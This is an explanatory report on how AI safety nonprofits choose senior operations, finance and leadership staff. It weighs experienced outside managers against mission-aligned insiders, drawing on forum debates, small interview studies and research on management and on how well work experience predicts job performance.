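# Experienced Outside Managers or Mission-Aligned Insiders: How AI Safety Nonprofits Choose Their Operations, Finance and Leadership Staff

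## The hiring choice facing AI safety nonprofits

AI safety nonprofits do, fund or support work to reduce the risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Some do technical research, such as testing new AI models for dangerous abilities. Others write policy proposals, make grants, or run courses and fellowships for newcomers to the field. As these organizations grow, they need senior people to manage staff, money and recruitment, and they disagree about where to find them. Some prefer to hire experienced managers from business, government or mainstream charities and let them learn about AI risk on the job. Others prefer to hire people who already belong to the AI safety community and share its view of the danger, and let them learn to manage.

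Most of what people in the field have written about this choice rests on interviews, small surveys and first-hand accounts. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring, draws heavily on a few people and organizations that publish a lot, and its author had been around the field for only four months. The author acknowledges these limits and lists the gaps, so the review is still useful as a rough guide.

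### How the field got its staff

Research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, grew out of the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. (Hiring managers also use "alignment" in a largely unrelated sense, to mean a candidate's agreement with the organization's mission.) A few established academics took up the subject. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about it in 2003, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016. According to Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, most of their colleagues dismissed the subject as fringe until quite recently.

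That left researchers with few places to work. Universities were slow and short of computing power, and US federal agencies had little interest in funding alignment research. AI companies had the computing power but began restricting what their staff could publish. Many researchers chose nonprofits instead and turned to private donors. Those donors very often had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good and that made AI a priority early. The best known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* guesses that it supplies well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which has nonetheless criticized the field's closeness.

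Staff came through the same networks as the money. The paper *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how people interested in EA, existential risk and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions) merged into one group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. Much of this happened through web forums and career advising. A student might join a campus reading group, follow debates on LessWrong, take career advice from someone in the movement, and end up working on AI risk among people who had done the same.

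A 2023 Coefficient Giving survey gives some indication of how common this route was. It asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, an open-ended question about the four main influences on their careers. Bergal reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that 25% named a university group, 20% named the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, 12% named EA conferences and 11% named Yudkowsky's writing. The funder ran the survey itself and found some respondents through organizations that do this kind of recruiting, so the percentages probably overstate the influence of such programmes. They also mostly describe 2020 to 2022. Bergal's impression is that newcomers now more often find AI safety without going through EA first.

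Because AI safety recruits on campuses and most of its entry programmes teach research, its staff tend to be young and trained in research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects research fellowships to turn out 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, while few programmes prepare anyone to run an organization. It also suggests, though without statistics, that a significant share of the field's nonprofit leaders are or were researchers, and adds that when a leader leaves, a researcher may take over from a sense of duty. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the research nonprofit Apollo Research, came through research. Hobbhahn received a copy of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in the first week of university in 2015, later started and paused a machine learning doctorate, and took a research fellowship in early 2023 before Apollo. Researchers can also end up running operations. *What new AI safety orgs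 get wrong about operations*, by someone who has spent 12 years setting up organizations in other sectors, observes that in the first year the subject expert often does the operations work, badly, in time that should have gone to research.

### What the senior posts involve

Operations is the work that keeps an organization running: contracts, payroll, personnel, recruiting, offices, events and internal systems. A company of several thousand people has a department for each. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs introductory courses on AI risk, spoke to hiring managers at AI safety organizations with fewer than 50 staff. At that size, one person covers several of these areas, so job titles are a poor guide to what people do.

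The chief operating officer (COO) helps the other leaders settle strategy and then builds what is needed to carry it out, such as a management structure, a pay policy and a hiring process. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a 2026 career guide based partly on interviews with people in the field, compares the COO to a strategy consultant who stays on to implement the advice. In a small team, the COO may also personally run a hiring round or an event.

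A chief of staff works for one leader, usually the chief executive, to free up that person's time. Some sit in on most meetings, manage the leader's inbox and pick up whatever needs doing. Others take over a fixed part of the leader's work, such as managing several employees or handling communications. Both kinds aim eventually to make decisions as the leader would, with little supervision, so whether the two people think alike matters more than in most jobs.

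A head of finance keeps the accounts, prepares budgets, monitors cash and reports to donors on how their grants were spent. Many small nonprofits have no such person. An 80,000 Hours guide reports that COOs almost always hand payroll and taxes to other staff or outside consultants, and few people in the dispute think a bookkeeper needs views on AI. But the guide gives budgeting as an example of a task that calls for knowledge of the field. How much to spend this year and how much to hold back depends partly on how soon the organization expects AI to transform the world.

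Programme managers design and run fellowships, workshops, publications and events. They propose a strategy, define success, bring in experts and carry out the plan. Research managers have a similar role, planning projects and looking after the people doing them. They need some grasp of the research, though less than the researchers have. The guide also lists a recruiting lead among the senior posts, and this person's work includes judging how a candidate's views fit the mission.

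### Insiders and outside managers

An insider is a candidate whom people in the AI safety or EA community already know, through work, study programmes or personal ties. An outside manager gained management experience in business, government or mainstream nonprofits and has little or no history in the community. These labels describe where a person comes from. Employers care about two other things: whether the candidate can manage, and whether the candidate is committed to the mission, in the sense of putting it first when it conflicts with other aims. (Commitment is different again from knowledge of the field, which a person can pick up later.) Origin predicts both only loosely, and the combinations look like this:

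| | Strong commitment to reducing AI risk | Little or no commitment so far |
|---|---|---|
| Long management experience | Committed outsiders and experienced insiders. Either camp would hire them. | The typical outside manager: has run teams and budgets, and has given AI risk little thought. |
| Little management experience | The typical insider: knows the arguments and the people, and may never have managed anyone. | Seldom in the running for a senior post. |

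Some people do fit the top left-hand box. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were making deliberate and substantial efforts to move into the field. Most of them had come forward after an earlier article by the same team, so the interviews show that committed outsiders exist but not how many there are. The operations builder with 12 years in other sectors, who was learning about AI safety while helping to set up a new community, is another example. Others are insiders who gained experience by staying. Rachel Weinberg, one of the people whose careers Bergal describes, is both an insider and an experienced event organizer. She met EA through friends in high school, started a university group, helped rescue a conference that had lost its venue, ran another in 2024 and then founded a third, The Curve.

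Such people are scarce, however. Experienced managers have jobs, families and better-paid options, and little time for the courses and conferences where they might learn the field and meet its employers. They also have trouble proving themselves, because good management, unlike research, leaves little that an outsider can inspect. 80,000 Hours describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which employers want to see good strategic decisions about AI safety from people who have had no chance to make any. Insiders have little incentive to take up management. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that leading an organization in this field carries more risk than a technical research post but often brings no more reward, whereas companies and public offices reward leaders more than technical staff.

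As a result, according to the same review's anecdotal account, an employer looking for both qualities mostly meets "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". The dispute matters only when no applicant is both committed and experienced. The nonprofit then has to decide which quality it would rather try to develop after hiring, or leave the post empty and keep looking.

### Why the choice is pressing in 2026

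One reason is that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving recruitment post. That money has not yet been granted, but organizations are already planning to grow. 80,000 Hours knows of at least one AI safety nonprofit that intends to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year. An organization growing that fast has to hire managers, and managers of managers, so quickly that it is hard to wait for junior insiders to gain experience.

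Employers also report that these posts are hard to fill. The same guide cites two talent surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker, in which organizations struggled most to fill senior management and operations posts: COOs, chiefs of staff, directors of operations, and senior programme or people managers. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports an 80,000 Hours survey of 38 leaders, who put good chiefs of staff among the hardest people to find. This may well be one of the two surveys cited in the guide, so it is safer not to count it as a third. 80,000 Hours advises people on moving into such jobs and lists vacancies, so it has an interest in the demand being real, but the employers who answered had less reason to exaggerate.

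In spring 2026, Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, and Constellation, which runs a shared workspace in the San Francisco Bay Area, reported that research vacancies at many organizations attract dozens of qualified applicants. They said vacancies outside research often draw hundreds of applications, of which between zero and five meet the core requirements. Kairos and Constellation based these figures on their own experience and on anecdotes from organizations they know. At the time, they were launching the Generator Residency, a three-month training programme for the kind of staff they said was missing.

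Those core requirements were strong mission alignment, meaningful knowledge of AI safety, and general competence. Someone who had run a large charity well for 15 years but had never read about AI risk would fail the first two. So the figure measures how few people meet employers' current requirements, but not how many of the hundreds rejected would have done the job well after a few months of learning, which is what the two camps disagree about.

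### The two positions in brief

The case for outside managers rests on the idea that senior management is a skill in its own right. Delivering work on time and within budget, coaching a team and spotting the obstacle that is holding everyone up take years to learn, and these skills carry over from one industry to another. *Why it's so hard to get experienced senior managers for EA*, an August 2026 forum post, points out that companies regularly recruit managers into areas they barely know, and that good managers are used to steep learning curves. Many of the best have never heard of EA because it is so young, and they expect a recruiter or a colleague to approach them rather than having to compete with 200 other applicants. The post advises looking for a management record first, checking in the interview that the candidate's ethics and enthusiasm fit, and then giving the new manager working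 time to get up to speed. This approach keeps a test of commitment but does not require candidates to be experts in the field already. The post draws on its author's experience of working with such managers elsewhere and offers no record of how they fared in AI safety.

Defenders of insiders reply that the hard part of a senior post is judgement, which at these organizations depends on beliefs that ordinary management doesn't teach. An organization that thinks humanity could go extinct within ten years will reasonably spend, hire and take risks in ways that would look reckless at a hospital charity. A capable manager who does not grasp why may run it smoothly but with the wrong priorities, and overstretched colleagues have little time to explain. One unnamed expert told 80,000 Hours that they would give up several years of management experience to get a candidate who could clearly stand in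 for the organization's leaders on strategy. Many organizations already act on this view by training and promoting their early-career staff, betting that these staff will learn to manage sooner than an outside manager would learn the mission.

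## What "value alignment" means in a job interview

Both camps want managers who care about the mission, but an interviewer cannot observe that directly. The interviewer has to guess how a candidate will behave two years into the job from a CV, some answers and the candidate's choice of words. People in AI safety often call what they are looking for "value alignment", and they use the phrase for at least three different qualities.

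Mission alignment, or commitment, means putting the organization's goal ahead of pay, status or a bigger team. Context is knowledge of the field, including which organizations exist, what each is trying to do, how AI might cause a catastrophe, and what the experts argue about. Fluency is ease with the community's vocabulary, such as "x-risk" for existential risk (a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future) and "p(doom)" for a personal estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster. These qualities often occur together, because people who care about a subject tend to read about it and pick up its jargon. But a journalist who covers AI safety for a hostile magazine may have excellent context and no commitment.

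Culture fit often comes up alongside value alignment. It means being comfortable with an organization's working habits and social norms, and a candidate can lack it while sharing the mission completely.

A forum discussion from June 2026 shows how easily people switch between these meanings. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Emily Marais (2026) described spending six months trying to move into the field from freelance web design. People at an EA conference in London had advised Marais to become more visible and to signal alignment. A commenter, DW11, asked why anyone hiring a web designer or a personnel manager needed so much signalling. Marais replied that the point was more to understand the field and its terminology, and that "alignment" might have been the wrong word. Another commenter, Mark Aiken, thought it was the right word because employers were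 judging commitment to the cause.

DW11 then illustrated the difference between the two ideas with an example from an unrelated job. DW11 understands the employer's product and knows why the company is building it and who is involved, but has a low opinion of the product and would probably leave for a better offer. An employer who tested only for context would rate DW11 highly and might not foresee the resignation.

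### Gáspár's account of context

The most detailed description of context comes from *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles* by Gergő Gáspár, who writes a blog on building the AI safety field and posts on the EA Forum as gergo (2025). Dozens of experienced people at EA conferences told Gáspár much the same story. They had taken an introductory course, decided to change careers and applied for very selective jobs. Employers rejected them early without giving reasons, even for posts more junior than the ones they already held. One of them was baffled to be rejected in the first round for chief of staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). After attending an EA Global conference, the same person told Gáspár, "Oh, I get it now."

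Gáspár's explanation is that such people have the skills but lack context, or fail to show it. The post divides context into several parts:

- The landscape: what the various organizations do, their theories of change (how they expect their activities to lead to the result they want), and the different ways AI could cause harm.
- Concepts: a list of more than twenty, from existential risk and expected value to "moral patienthood", the question of which beings' interests count morally.
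- People and books: authors such as Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, and also the field's best-known opponents and their motives.
- Culture and history: how AI safety and EA grew up, what the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX did to the movement, and why AI safety is now trying to distance itself from EA.

Gáspár adds that candidates do not need to agree with the assumptions behind these concepts, and he expects many of the items to matter less as the field grows beyond its EA origins.

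Besides knowledge, Gáspár's list counts how many newsletters a candidate follows, how much networking they have done, whether they have volunteered, and how much they have written on the forums. A well-informed insider will usually have done these things, but a badly informed one may have done them too. Chris Leong, a commenter, thought the list was too long and gave the example of one technologist no jobseeker needed to look up. Gáspár agreed and deleted the name.

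The list also mixes shallow knowledge with deep knowledge. A candidate can learn what "x-risk" means in a minute. Tom Rowlands, who worked at Open Philanthropy but was commenting personally, pointed out that a financier who wants to become a grantmaker may need to know the strengths and weaknesses of different theories of change, and how funding works across the field. An interviewer who checks only vocabulary learns very little about whether a candidate can make that kind of judgement.

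Gáspár then draws a chart with skills on the vertical axis and context on the horizontal. Different jobs require different amounts of each, and a candidate's chances improve towards the top right-hand corner. Experienced newcomers rank high on skills but too low on context. The chart helps explain why candidates with strong CVs can be rejected, and it gives newcomers something to work on. But it has no axis for commitment, so if DW11 moved to an AI safety nonprofit and was just as knowledgeable and indifferent there, DW11 would still appear in the top right-hand corner.

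Gáspár discusses commitment separately, defending employers who care about value alignment, and lists five questions that hiring managers ask themselves. They turn out to concern several different things:

| What the hiring manager wonders | What the answer would reveal |
|---|---|
| Does this person understand the risks and implications of very powerful AI? | Context |
| Does this person worry about catastrophe, and would they put it ahead of present-day problems? | Mission alignment |
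| Has this person thought deeply about timelines, meaning how soon such AI might arrive? | Mostly context |
| Will this person fit the organization's culture? | Culture fit |
| How much will we argue about strategy because this person doesn't "get" some things? | Context, or an honest disagreement |

Only the second question is directly about commitment. The last is especially hard to interpret, because a manager who understands the organization's strategy but disagrees with it will cause as many arguments as one who never understood it. Gáspár expects employers hiring for senior posts to avoid this risk by choosing a less experienced candidate with more context and alignment.

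David Kristoffersson, a hiring manager at a small AI safety and governance group, disagreed with part of this in the comments. Kristoffersson wanted candidates who hoped to have an impact, had thought about AI risk and fairly short timelines, and took both seriously, but did not much mind whether they knew the community's language, people or events. Gáspár asked whether candidates would at least need terms such as "x-risk" and "takeoff speed" (how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it). Kristoffersson said they would need to know "x-risk" and understand the idea of fast AI development, but would not need the phrase "takeoff speed". Kristoffersson also thought anyone interested in the group's jobs would probably grasp the idea of moral patienthood without knowing the term.

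Kristoffersson separates concepts from the words for them, and suspects that people enjoy insider words partly because using them shows who belongs. The standard is still demanding, because a candidate has to hold certain beliefs about AI that many good managers don't. Kristoffersson had set out to hire beyond the community while keeping the same focus on the mission, and warned jobseekers that other employers might not think this way.

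### Two interview studies of hiring

Gáspár and Kristoffersson were each generalizing from their own experience. In 2026 a team of two published a pair of interview studies. For the first, they approached about 20 organizations and heard back from 12. They completed seven interviews, one of them a follow-up with an earlier interviewee, and received one written reply. Their respondents were senior staff who ran operations, finance or hiring, mostly at governance and field-building organizations. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, the second study, included 18 interviews with experienced professionals and 7 with organization leaders and people who match candidates to jobs.

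The researchers used thematic analysis, a common way of finding patterns in interviews. They read the transcripts and their own notes, labelled passages by topic, grouped the labels into themes and compared the themes across interviews. An AI model helped with the first round of labelling, and the researchers then went through all of it by hand.

Both authors were changing careers into AI safety at their own expense, one from running operations at architecture and IT firms and the other from technology leadership. They acknowledge that this makes them more likely to see a problem, and that they began with a solution in mind, fellowships for people who are not researchers. The professionals who answered their call for interviewees may also be unusually frustrated, since people who have struggled to enter the field have more reason to respond. The counts below are therefore best read as examples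 of what happens in AI safety hiring, and they are weak evidence of how often it happens.

The first study found that employers disagree about what to screen for. Some put alignment first and will consider a committed candidate who knows little about the field, because they think people can learn about it after starting but an employer can do little about a lack of commitment. Others put competence first. They assume that most applicants are already aligned, since anyone who applies for an obscure career with modest pay has shown some commitment, and they think heavy screening for alignment only drives away good people.

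The team's other findings cast doubt on the assumption that applying shows commitment. Employers told them that AI tools have made applications so easy to produce that a large number of applicants no longer indicates real interest. One organization received 670 applications for a single post. Recruiters also described CVs that matched the job advertisement too closely to be genuine, and applicants who could not discuss their listed experience on a call.

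The alignment-first approach has a different weakness. The authors suspect that hiring managers mistake low context for low alignment, and the second study suggests how. Five interviewees on the hiring side independently described questions that were meant to test values but instead tested familiarity with the community: which events the candidate had attended, which programmes they had completed, and whether they knew the vocabulary. A manager who wants to give committed newcomers a chance may still turn them down because of questions like these. Insiders' history in the community, meanwhile, counts twice, as evidence of both knowledge and commitment.

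These signals have some value. Someone who has spent years of weekends at AI risk events probably cares, and DW11 thought that a long history in the community predicts that a person will stay. An interviewer can learn much less from the lack of such a history, since the candidate may be indifferent or may have first heard of the subject last year.

Courses and fellowships also make it hard to separate context from commitment. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, fellowships give newcomers context and help them prove mission alignment to employers. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* promotes BlueDot's own 30-hour course as a source of context and a strong sign of motivation to employers. Several leaders in Barnes's survey said that a BlueDot course or a fellowship can give a talented person enough context for jobs outside technical research. Thirty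 hours is rather little evidence of commitment, since a merely curious person could also finish the course.

The employers who spoke to BlueDot also wanted candidates to explain from their own perspective why the work matters, and ideally to have made career choices that reflect that belief. This comes closer to testing commitment, because a newcomer can answer in ordinary words and a career sacrifice is harder to fake than a phrase, but it still favours people who can afford the sacrifice. Marais had volunteered on two projects and treated paid work as a side project for half a year. Karen Maria Alston, who was attempting a similar move, wondered in the comments whether the field was selecting people who could afford long uncertainty over those who could contribute most.

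People also interpret public writing in different ways. Advisers repeatedly told Marais to write publicly to show alignment, clear thinking and initiative. The leaders Barnes surveyed gave similar advice, but mainly because published work shows that a candidate can do the job and is energetic and reasonable. Marais doubted that writing was a good use of time for, say, an operations specialist. Ben West, who was trying to hire non-research staff, agreed and suggested that candidates demonstrate success in the work they want to be hired for.

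Competence is also hard to judge when the evidence comes from outside the field. In the second interview study, three organizations said they had difficulty interpreting such credentials, and nine candidates did not know which signals counted. Employers had asked one recruiter to look for taste, judgement and a unique online presence, but had not agreed on what these meant. A candidate with ten years of product experience heard that building something would demonstrate initiative, but nobody could say what to build. Another began describing the same career differently depending on whether an employer seemed to care more about alignment or competence. In a comment on the published article, a public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, said several people in AI safety had told them that former officials are too rigid and rule-bound. The commenter's own work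 had largely involved making decisions about new problems with too little information.

One hiring manager described a different experience in a separate EA Forum discussion. The manager found it hard to imagine a committed candidate failing to show that commitment, and had hired at least four people who didn't look like typical EA candidates. But the manager thought the organization could easily have passed over two or three of them if the person reading their CVs had not realized what made them stand out.

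### Four candidates and what the tests would miss

Suppose that four people apply for jobs at a small AI safety nonprofit.

The finance director of a hospice charity read about AI risk in a newspaper, kept reading, and would take a large pay cut to help. She has never heard the word "x-risk". A manager who asks about conferences or listens for jargon will conclude that she doesn't care. Questions about context would show that she knows little about the field, and would mislead only a manager who took that to mean she doesn't care. Kristoffersson, who expects candidates to know about x-risk, might hesitate until the director explained the idea in her own words. A budgeting exercise would show that she can do the accounts, but an employer who relied on it alone would miss her commitment, which is the best reason to prefer her to other accountants.

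A payroll specialist with a spotless record thinks that talk of human extinction is overblown. An alignment-first manager will find out that he doesn't share the mission, and may wrongly infer that he would do the payroll badly. A competence-first manager may make the opposite mistake of taking his application as a sign of commitment, when he applied because the office is near his house. He will do very well on a work test, a sample of the job's tasks. According to the first interview study, both kinds of employer give these tests the most weight when hiring for operations. The danger is that his result persuades someone to make him head of operations, where he would have to decide which of the nonprofit's projects gets staff first, a judgement the test did not measure.

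An executive might leave a senior job in industry because she is convinced that AI could kill everyone, yet dislike the office culture at an AI safety nonprofit. She might be exhausted by the norms that the first interview study describes, such as extreme openness about one's reasoning, disregard for convention and constant attention to cost-effectiveness. A manager who counts culture fit as part of value alignment will judge her uncommitted. But if the manager tests only her beliefs, they will assume that she'll settle in because she is so worried about AI, and may lose her within a year.

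The last candidate posts on the forums every day. He has read the books, knows the people, has views on timelines and can explain movingly why the work matters. He also leaves invoices unpaid for weeks because he finds them dull. His answers to questions about vocabulary, context, events and motives would all support hiring him. A two-hour work test may also support hiring him, since it can show that he is able to reconcile an account but not that he will do it every month without supervision.

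In a comment on *EA organizations often underrate experience relative to "intelligence" and "value alignment"*, West says people sometimes confuse sincerely trying to do well at the job one was hired for, which West considers very valuable, with professing to care about the mission without doing anything. By that standard, the payroll specialist is a better colleague than the forum regular, even though only the forum regular believes in the cause. The forum regular also falls short of mission alignment as defined here, because he avoids boring work even when the goal requires it. A former colleague who had to chase the invoices is the person most likely to know this.

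## What management experience adds, and how well it transfers

A nonprofit that hired the forum regular and spent a year chasing his invoices might decide to hire a proven manager next time and teach that person about AI afterwards. The argument for this depends on five claims: management is a distinct skill, it takes years to acquire, few people in the AI safety community have it, it transfers between fields, and an experienced manager can learn about AI safety faster than an AI safety specialist can learn to manage.

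The August 2026 forum post on recruiting senior managers contains most of this argument. The writer concedes that favoring experienced managers is unfair to people who have immersed themselves in the movement and applied for hundreds of its jobs, but thinks using the available money well matters more. The writer adds that some managers near the end of their careers might work for a nominal salary. The writer is not a senior manager and relies on personal impressions, so the claims need support from other evidence.

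### Why management takes years to learn

*Some notes on common challenges building EA orgs* (2022) lists the problems that Ben Kuhn, an engineering manager at the payments company Wave, repeatedly encountered while advising EA organizations on management. Many managers were doing the job for the first time, and almost everyone who managed other managers was new to that. First-time managers tended to avoid giving difficult feedback, coach their staff too little and miss signs of burnout. People managing managers for the first time often failed to plan far enough ahead for the hires that growth would require, or promoted the wrong people.

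Kuhn's explanation is that such decisions take a long time to show their effects, so someone who has managed for a year or two has not yet seen how they turn out. 80,000 Hours similarly describes a top candidate as someone who led operations while an organization grew from a handful of staff to 30 or more, or from 30 to 100 or more. Growth on that scale usually takes a few years, so a manager can't quickly gain experience of it several times.

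Kuhn had talked to only a few organizations, called the observations low-confidence, and noted that the most established organizations were less junior. Some commenters were harsher, and one thought moderate incompetence had been the norm at many EA organizations. Kuhn asked whether employers undervalued experience or simply couldn't find it. Yonatan Cale replied with examples suggesting that they undervalued it, including a funded, reputable organization whose draft advertisement for a key engineering post welcomed top graduates of coding bootcamps. Cale kept the organizations anonymous, so others can't check the examples.

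The 2026 interviews with operations, finance and hiring staff suggest that AI safety nonprofits have similar trouble. One interviewee said their colleagues were much younger on average than in any other sector they had worked in. Another described operations staff with no operations background who made decisions the way researchers would, and whose work then had to be corrected. A third joined a six-year-old organization that had kept no record of how it reached its decisions, and had to track down former staff to find out. Most of these interviewees run operations and may overrate the value of their own work, but the missing records are a concrete failure that an experienced manager would probably have prevented.

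### Good management and long service

The best evidence that management matters comes from weaving firms in India. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, gave free consulting to randomly chosen plants and compared them with a control group. The experiment covered 17 firms, 11 of them in the treatment group, according to *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, a summary by the research organization Innovations for Poverty Action. Consultants spent one month diagnosing problems and then four months helping the treatment plants adopt better practices.

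Productivity at those plants rose by 17% in the first year, through better quality, greater efficiency and smaller inventories. Within three years the firms had opened more plants. Bloom and colleagues concluded that a lack of information was the main reason the firms had not adopted these profitable practices earlier. Competition had not driven the badly managed firms out of business, partly because limits on managers' time kept better-managed firms from expanding.

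The effects partly lasted. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the plants in 2017, about nine years after the experiment began. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2018) reports that the treatment plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted, but a large gap remained between them and the control plants.

Because the researchers assigned the consulting at random, they could rule out that better firms choose better management. But they tested advice to existing firms, not the hiring of a new manager. Five months of outside help improved the firms without replacing the people in charge, so a defender of insiders could reasonably propose the same for an AI safety nonprofit. The setting is also very different, because a weaving firm can count its cloth and its defects, while a policy institute may never find out whether its work reduced the risk from AI.

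Employers hiring a manager usually have to judge from a CV, which mostly shows how long the candidate has worked and in what jobs. That information is a poor guide to how well the person will do. In *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*, Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019) combined 81 samples of workers to see whether the experience people bring to an employer predicts how they do there. They reported the result as a correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly.

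The correlation between experience and job performance was .06, based on 44 samples and 11,785 workers. Counting only experience in relevant tasks, jobs or occupations raised it only to .07. Experience had a correlation of .11 with performance in training and .00 with whether people stayed or left. It predicted performance somewhat better when people had just started a job, though few of the studies addressed this.

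A later review, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), also gives .07 for years of job experience, compared with .18 in a much-cited 1998 summary. The newer figure probably draws on many of the same studies as the 2019 analysis, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

It may help to turn these correlations into odds. Suppose that an employer compares two randomly chosen workers, and that experience and performance both follow the usual bell curve. With a correlation of .07, the more experienced of the two will be the better performer about 52 times in 100, barely better than tossing a coin. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, have a correlation of .42 in Sackett and colleagues' review. Picking the person with the higher interview score would be right about 64 times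 in 100. (Work samples, at .33, fall in between.)

These findings do not contradict the Indian experiment, because Bloom and colleagues changed what managers did, while Van Iddekinge and colleagues looked at how much experience workers had. The Indian plants already had managers, presumably with many years in the trade, but some of them had not heard of practices that would have made the plants more productive. Fifteen years of running a plant can look impressive on a CV even if the manager never tracked its inventory.

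Van Iddekinge's team gives much the same explanation in an article for LSE Business Review. Most measures of experience record that someone held a job but not how well they did it, and jobs with the same title can differ greatly between organizations. In Florida State University's *Work experience poor predictor of future job performance* (2019), Van Iddekinge adds that experience may still matter, and that the problem lies in how employers measure it.

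The averages also cover many kinds of work, so they are weak evidence about senior managers in particular. Sackett and colleagues report considerable variation around the .07. In most settings the true correlation is probably between about −.07 and .21, and running an organization could be near the top of that range. The value of an extra year may also depend on how much experience someone already has. Going from no management experience to five years might make a large difference, and going from 15 to 20 almost none. A single correlation across everyone would then hide the early gain. AI safety nonprofits often choose between someone who has managed and someone who never has, and the pooled figures don't show how much that difference matters.

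The research counts against an advertisement that demands ten years in a senior role and rejects everyone with eight. It is less of a problem for the August 2026 post, whose writer had in mind managers who have motivated teams and succeed at nearly everything they do. Those managers are chosen for their results, so an employer who follows the post's advice has to find out what a candidate's teams achieved and what the candidate did to bring it about, neither of which can be judged from the length of a career.

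### What happens when managers change employers

Even a manager with an excellent record may do worse in a new organization. *Paying More to Get Less* (Bidwell 2011) examines this using 2003 to 2009 personnel records from the US investment banking arm of a financial company. The records cover 5,260 workers and 7,129 job spells (periods one person spent in one job). Bidwell compared people who reached similar jobs by different routes, allowing for rank, type of work, department or division, and other differences.

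The external hires had more experience and education than the workers the bank promoted, and the bank initially paid them about 18% more. Yet they received lower performance ratings for roughly the first two years. At any given time, they were about 61% more likely to lose the job and 21% more likely to quit. Those who stayed got their next promotion sooner.

The gap in ratings closed after about two years. Bidwell found that individual hires improved over time, so the gap did not close only because the weakest had left. They most likely improved because they were learning how this particular bank worked. External hires' ratings were low on average but varied widely. They were much more likely than promoted workers to receive below-median ratings but only slightly less likely to receive the top one. A bank with thousands of employees can absorb a few bad hires more easily than a 15-person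 nonprofit can absorb a bad hire as its only operations director.

This supports AI safety insiders less strongly than it first appears to, because the inside candidates in Bidwell's study already worked at the same bank. An AI safety insider may come from a different nonprofit and have to learn the new employer's systems and people like anyone else. Workers in the study who were promoted into a different unit also did worse than other promoted workers, and often about as badly as external hires. That counts against the common practice in AI safety of having a researcher take over operations, which changes both their rank and their occupation.

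| Route into the job at the bank | Early performance | Nearest case at an AI safety nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion within the same unit | Better than external hires for about two years | An operations associate becomes head of operations |
| Promotion and transfer to another unit at once | Often similar to external hires | A researcher becomes chief operating officer |
| Hiring from outside the bank | Lower at first, then catches up | An outside manager, or an insider from another nonprofit |

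The comparison in the middle row is rough because these moves made up only 3% of the data and most were probably smaller changes than a move from research to operations. All the ratings came from managers, who may favour people they know. But Bidwell found a larger gap on the measure closest to concrete targets, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation.

Outside managers often expect a recruiter or a colleague to approach them. At the bank, recruits who came through employment agencies and search firms performed worse than both those whom an employee had recommended and those who had applied unprompted. Bidwell suggests that the bank may have trusted its recruiters too much. A recommendation from someone who has worked with the manager may therefore be more useful than a search firm's shortlist.

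The bank's records cover staff at many levels. The best-known study of top executives, published by Boris Groysberg, Andrew McLean and Nitin Nohria in 2006, followed 20 who left General Electric, a company famous for training managers, to lead other firms between 1989 and 2001. Investors clearly expected their skills to transfer. According to the personnel magazine Workforce, the hiring company's share price jumped in 17 of the 20 cases, and the average gain in market value across the group was $1.1 billion.

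Later results varied widely. The researchers sorted the executives into cost-cutters, growers and managers of cyclical businesses, and compared these profiles with what each new company needed. Nine matched and 11 did not. Adam Smith, Esq. (2006), a website about the business of law firms, reports that the matched companies' shares beat expectations by an average of 14.1% a year, while the mismatched ones fell short by 39.8%. The direction of this result is more reliable than its size, because the figures are second-hand and the group is so small that a couple of very bad outcomes could drag down the average.

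Two cases in the same account show a good match and a poor one between a manager's experience and a company's needs. Steve Bennett came from GE's finance arm to the software company Intuit, which needed growth, and over five years its revenue rose by an average of 17% a year. John Trani had led a long expansion at GE's plastics business before moving to the toolmaker Stanley Works, where sales were flat and the job was to control costs. Three years later its shares were lagging by 10% a year, presumably because the job called for a different kind of management.

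The researchers distinguished five kinds of skill:

- General management, such as raising and using money and developing people.
- Strategic expertise, in cutting costs, growing, or handling cyclical markets.
- Knowledge of an industry's technology and regulation.
- Working relationships with particular colleagues.
- Knowledge of one company's routines, culture and informal structure.

An outside manager who joins an AI safety nonprofit brings general management skills but leaves most of their relationships behind and knows little about the field. Whether their strategic expertise transfers depends on what they have done before. Somebody who has just expanded a charity from 30 staff to 80 fits a nonprofit planning similar growth, while somebody who has spent a decade cutting a hospital's budget may not. Even familiarity with one employer's routines can be useful if the next employer has similar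 ones. In the 2026 study, the interviewee with the most direct hiring experience thought that nonprofit experience was the strongest sign of a good operations candidate, ahead of AI safety experience or general professional experience. People who have worked at nonprofits already know about compliance duties and funding cycles. This is one person's opinion, but it agrees with the GE study that the type of experience matters more than the amount.

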